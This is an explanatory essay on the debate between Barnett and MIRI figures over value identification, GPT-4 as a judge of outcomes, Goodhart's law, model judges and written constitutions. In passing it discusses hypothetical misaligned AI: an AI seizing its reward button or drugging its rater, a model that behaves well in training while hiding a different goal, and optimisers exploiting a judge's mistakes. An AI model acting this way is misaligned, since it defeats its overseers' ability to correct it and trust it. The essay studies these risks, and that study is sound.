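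Barnett's claim was about value identification, the problem of obtaining a usable function that tells valuable outcomes from others. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't solve this problem, because it might lie when asked about an outcome, or stay silent. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, gives its verdicts openly and in plain words. His argument had three steps:

1. MIRI had suggested that it would be hard to obtain an explicit function whose verdicts on outcomes match those of ordinary people.
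2. GPT-4 already came close to such a function for outcomes described in text, and later models would probably be about as good as a person.
3. Value identification was therefore easier than MIRI had suggested.

He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, that value identification was completely solved, or that alignment as a whole was easy.

To support the first step, Barnett quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares retold a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene fairly realistic for fiction about AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

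Barnett quoted a passage from Arbital about a function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value. According to the passage, having such a function would probably solve "the whole problem" of value identification in superintelligence. That function would have to do much more than one that answers questions about situations described in a paragraph. Bensinger also pointed out that Arbital's page on value identification was only three sentences long and that the term didn't appear on MIRI's website. Even so, Barnett's quotations show that MIRI treated stating the right goal as a serious problem, separate from getting a machine to pursue it.

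### Ball bearings and telephone calls

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values mattered because it meant there was more to put in. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, because the machine might need them but they would be no reason to expect it to work.

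Barnett replied that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting, that MIRI expected AI to fail at prediction. One commenter then summarised the disagreement in terms Barnett accepted. In this summary, MIRI argues that human values are so complex that nobody will get them into an AI by luck, while Barnett argues that a short piece of code can now refer to those values by calling GPT and asking it what is good.

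Bensinger objected that a short piece of code could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered. People have always been able to judge ordinary moral questions, so he wanted to know what GPT-4 added.

Earlier alignment work suggests why a language model might be useful as a judge. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model in 2017 because people couldn't watch everything their agent did. A language model can judge millions of cases, and commenters added that it can take in far more of an AI's reasoning than a stranger on the telephone could. It is therefore cheaper than a human judge and often better informed. But as Bensinger pointed out, these advantages don't make its judgement better than a person's when both have the same information.

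Soares thought Barnett had picked the wrong test, because it isn't hard to work out that somebody should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He thought the hard part was "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", which he didn't think ordinary people could do directly either. GPT-4's answers didn't surprise him, as he recalled predicting to researchers at another laboratory, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions.

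Both Soares and Yudkowsky conceded some points. Soares guessed that being able to aim an AI at anything at all was more than 80% of the problem, and that choosing the target was the rest. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't expected anything like GPT-4 before superintelligence. He thought it slightly good news that sentences in human language might play a central part in how an AI thinks, but very bad news that AI had come from deep learning, because the inner workings of deep learning systems are so hard to understand.

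People also argued about the cauldron example. A commenter remembered MIRI saying repeatedly that nobody knew how to get a general AI to do a simple household task without trying to take over the world. People now give language models simple tasks every day. Bensinger, who had worked on MIRI's write-ups of the example, said it was a theoretical toy problem. He said nobody could write down a formal description of an optimiser that reliably fills a bucket and does nothing drastic, and he thought that was still true. He pointed to the talk's many qualifications about systems smart enough to foresee that somebody might switch them off.

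GPT-4's good behaviour on everyday tasks is therefore evidence against the story of the broom as many listeners understood it. It is weaker evidence about the formal problem, because nobody wrote GPT-4's goal as a formula and GPT-4 isn't a powerful optimiser.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Much of this argument goes back to Bensinger's September 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering the common objection that an AI smart enough to be dangerous would also be smart enough to know what its makers meant, so they could simply tell it to do what they meant.

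Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know what its programmers had meant, but argued that it would still act on the goal they had written when they understood human values poorly. An instruction to replace that goal with a better one would also have to be written in code, and nothing in the machine would fill in what the programmers had intended but left out. He added that they couldn't ask the superintelligence for help with the code, because they would need the code to build it.

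Barnett pointed out that the genie in the essay cares intensely about the goal in its code but not about the intention behind that goal. People now often quote the title as though nearly the opposite were true, with the genie understanding its instructions and ignoring them. On Barnett's reading, which fits the text, the programmers' first mistake is to write down the wrong goal. The essay is therefore about value identification as well as motivation.

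Language models that understand descriptions of good outcomes fairly well arrived before superintelligence, so programmers can consult them while building something more powerful. This undermines one part of Bensinger's argument, which assumed that programmers would have to define a good outcome before any machine understood the words. Programmers still have to make the more powerful system pursue what the language model describes, and Barnett agreed that nobody knew how to do that reliably.

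### What the wishes essay supports

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the 2007 essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to struggle to predict human values. He pointed out that the essay's central example isn't an AI, and wrote that its point about complexity is part of a larger argument about what somebody would have to get a superintelligence to want.

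The text clearly supports his complaint. The Outcome Pump has no mind and doesn't accept instructions in English, so it can't misunderstand anybody. The essay also allows for genies that do what their users should wish for, which would be possible only if a machine could know what that was.

The essay also supports much of Barnett's reading. The mother dies because the wisher supplied a poor function, which the pump applies exactly as given. Installing the function is easy in the story, since the wisher just types it in. The standard he fails to state is also his own, because the essay refers to the finite description that would cover "all the judgments you would make", not those of some wiser being. If the pump had used GPT-4 to score futures, the explosion would presumably have ranked near the bottom.

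The larger argument, that it is hard to get complex values into a machine's preferences, depends on writings other than this story. The essay says that a safe genie must share its user's values, but it doesn't explain how an attempt to install them might fail. Yudkowsky is right that Barnett's evidence doesn't refute the essay. Barnett agreed, and said he was criticising how people had used the essay.

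In the discussion that followed the note, Barnett explained that he thought a good function would help because designers would only have to make an AI care about the output of one program, instead of all of human value, which is complicated. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because something physical has to compute it. If a person supplies the score by pressing a button, an AI that experiments will discover that it can also raise the score by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button. The same problem arises if a language model running on a computer supplies the score.

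Barnett expected people to remain in control of the supervision, partly because evaluation tends to be easier than generation (the checking–producing asymmetry). He was defending a claim about how easily a machine can judge outcomes that people can't specify, but this defence relied on a claim about how easily people can check what a machine produces. Evidence that GPT-4 gives sensible moral answers supports only the first claim.

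### How much complexity matters

The same discussion separated two arguments that rely on the complexity of human values. In the first, people don't know how to choose an AI's goals, so its goals are partly a matter of luck, and luck is unlikely to produce something as complicated as human values. In the second, people could choose the goals, but complicated values take a lot of work to describe. Barnett's evidence bears only on the second argument.

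Another participant noticed that the argument from luck hardly depends on human values being complex. A description of 20 binary digits is very short, but a random guess has only about a one in a million chance of matching it. An AI with random goals would almost certainly have the wrong ones even if human values were simple.

Training rewards behaviour that people like, so the goal a model learns depends on which goals fit that behaviour and how easily training finds each of them. A commenter argued that a better understanding of the world makes every goal easier to describe, including the bad ones. Suppose that it takes 1,000 digits to describe what people value and 990 to describe what people will rate highly, and that training is half as likely to find a goal for each extra digit. Training is then 1,024 times as likely to find the second goal, which is the wrong one. If a model understands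 people so well that the descriptions shrink to 30 and 20 digits, the ratio stays the same. These numbers are invented, and the gap might shrink too, but the example shows that a shorter description isn't enough on its own for training to favour the right goal.

### Predicting, reporting, withstanding a search and acting

The participants often talked past one another because "knows what is good" could refer to any of four properties of a machine. The table applies each property to the burning building.

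| Property | What it would mean for the rescue | How far GPT-4's behaviour is evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human verdicts | The model can work out that people would reject the explosion | Strong evidence for ordinary cases |
| Reporting them honestly | It tells you so when you ask | Good evidence where people can check the answer |
| Staying accurate under a strong search | It still rejects bad rescues that an optimiser has chosen because they score well | Almost none |
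| Acting on them | A system that could cause the explosion doesn't | Some, for everyday tasks |

Barnett's argument needs the first two properties, and his emphasis on openness was about honest reporting. One commenter found it implausible that GPT-4 was hiding different opinions, since it didn't seem clever enough to keep up the pretence. But whenever people judge correctly, a model that reports what it takes to be good gives the same answers as one that says what people will approve of. People can judge answers about flat tyres, so a conversation about them doesn't distinguish the two models. The SmartVault example was designed to distinguish them, using a case where the owner can't tell whether the camera shows a real diamond.

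The pump shows why the third property is much harder to achieve. The language model would score descriptions of futures, and the pump would search for the future with the best-scoring description. That future might be a rescue, a fire that damages the scanner so that it describes a rescue, or a strange event that the model misjudges because nobody has written about anything like it. *The Pointers Problem* relates this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people aim at it. It argues that a value function has to be very close to the truth before anyone optimises it, and that an approximate one is almost never good enough.

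Soares also had this property in mind. He predicted trouble for anyone who found the concept of "moral" inside GPT-4 and told a powerful AI to push as far as possible in that direction. He recalled Yudkowsky imagining an AI that could test whether its goal was what people value or what they approve of, by building something that only looked good and seeing whether people approved.

Experiments with model judges give some support to this worry. In work by Kenton and colleagues, for example, forged comments fooled the judge. That judge was weaker than the best current models, but so was the model searching for the judge's mistakes.

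On the fourth property, Bensinger argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has bad preferences. An AI that is wrong about chemistry will fail at chemistry, but one indifferent to human welfare can be an excellent chemist. A commenter replied that training can also penalise bad behaviour, and will do so as much as it penalises false beliefs if half of the training examples reward the AI for doing the right thing.

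Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose makers want it to create as many diamonds as possible. The AI actually wants to calculate digits of pi, but it believes that making diamonds is currently the best way to get the chance to do that later. It will behave exactly as its makers hope, so training has nothing to correct. The example shows that good behaviour in training doesn't prove good motives, but it doesn't show that training usually produces such an AI.

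It is also unclear what would settle the question. One participant asked how anybody knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't hold them, and what the difference would be inside a neural network. Another thought that language models do care about people's preferences, but not robustly. As a test, he said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without adding separate filters to catch what the models missed, make models impossible to trick into breaking their rules.

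### Present values and considered ones

Some of the confusion came from the word "values". A commenter who had read the whole exchange thought that Barnett and most other participants meant what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. MIRI meant something closer to Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. GPT-4 can report the first kind of values, but so can an ordinary person. The commenter thought that working out the second kind would take new moral ideas, which might be as hard to find as new scientific ones.

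Yudkowsky's older writing supports this interpretation. In 2008 he described the real problem of building a friendly AI as one of communication. He said that people hadn't imagined most of the borderline cases the future might contain, and would need "full-fledged moral arguments" to decide them. A collection of people's present verdicts could not include the results of arguments that nobody has had yet.

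Barnett accepted that the full problem was this ambitious but denied that avoiding disaster required solving it. Arbital had recommended starting with an AI that performs limited tasks, such as curing cancer without harming the patients, though it called even this extremely difficult. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that he was asking only for an AI that would be unlikely to kill everyone, not for perfect values or answers to contested moral dilemmas. Ordinary human judgement is surely good enough to recognise that outcome as bad.

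Other participants doubted that ordinary judgement was a high enough standard for a very powerful system. Barnett asked whether a moral and intelligent person who became godlike would destroy the world. One participant answered "probably yes", because a good neighbour doesn't necessarily make a good general, and people have had almost no practice at being a good god-emperor. Bensinger didn't think this was the central question. He would be satisfied with an AI that built the equipment to copy human brains into computers and then shut itself down, which it could do without settling any moral philosophy.

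Barnett also asked for a specific prediction of something in moral reasoning that people could do but models still couldn't by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to propose anything like extrapolating people's wishes. He argued that even a model that did might be a poor choice to carry out the idea, because small early errors in imitating human reflection could lead to very different conclusions.

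A person may not have a single set of considered values. Two equally reasonable ways of reflecting might lead her to different conclusions, and she would then have to choose between them using the values she has now. If so, a model's failure to report her considered values might not be a fault in the model.

### Models in place of human raters

While this argument continued, AI developers increasingly used language models to do work that human raters had done. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It finds that most of them never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead, which risks reducing complicated ideas that differ between cultures to a choice between two options. It also describes researchers replacing human annotators with artificial data and model judges, both to train AI systems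 and to evaluate them.

Researchers often measure a model judge by how often it agrees with people, which is a sensible start but can't show that the judge is right when people are unreliable. In Wu's study of chatbot answers, a model that reproduced the existing labels perfectly would have disagreed with the participants in almost half the cases. The experiments on debate don't settle whether people or models are generally better judges.

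Model judges also share some weaknesses with human judges, such as overrating long criticisms and missing the more plausible mistakes of stronger models. A standard benchmark, in which a reward model chooses between ordinary answers, may not reveal these weaknesses, just as it barely showed the effect of the labels Wu had reversed. Developers also tend to reuse the same judge, so a system that learns to exploit one of the judge's mistakes can do so every time.

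### Whether a constitution specifies anything

Some developers now write down the principles they want a model to follow. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. In one form of training with such principles, a language model reads a principle and two answers, then chooses the answer that fits the principle better. A reward model then learns from these choices. A rubric similarly sets out the criteria for judging answers to a single task.

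A principle such as "avoid serious harm" specifies in advance what people want, but no more precisely than the wishes that failed in 2007. When it works, it works because the model has learned from many examples what people call harm. The principle can be short because the model already contains most of the information needed to apply it. Bensinger had warned in 2013 that no spirit in the machine would know what a programmer meant by "friendliness". A language model has learned roughly what people mean by the word, although it may still apply it differently in unfamiliar cases.

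Whether an instruction works as a specification therefore depends on the machine that has to apply it. "Get my mother out safely" was useless to the Outcome Pump but is a workable instruction for a system that can recognise a safe rescue. The wording still matters. In *RubricBench*, raters did much worse with criteria written by a language model than with criteria written by people. A constitution relies on both specifying and recognising, because the people who write it decide which considerations should count and the model has to recognise when they apply.

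The people who wrote the document can't tell from it alone whether the model understands it as they do. They have to judge whether the model's verdicts on particular cases are right, so the process again depends on human judges, who may not have enough time or information.

The method should also work best for words that people use often. Yudkowsky argued that the properties he most wanted in a powerful AI, such as willingness to accept correction and a preference for having little impact, aren't part of everyday human life and so aren't in the training data. A commenter replied that people discuss such things constantly, since accepting correction roughly means continuing to do what certain people say. The training data does contain plenty of examples of employees who follow instructions, but none of a superintelligence that lets people switch it off, so a model would have to extend the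 idea to that case.

One advantage of a written constitution over a large collection of ratings is that outsiders can read it and object to it. Ahmed and colleagues worry that model judges could close off other ways for people to contest the values in AI systems. Publishing the principles partly addresses this concern, but critics would also need to see how the model applies them, because two models given the same sentence about harm could produce different verdicts.
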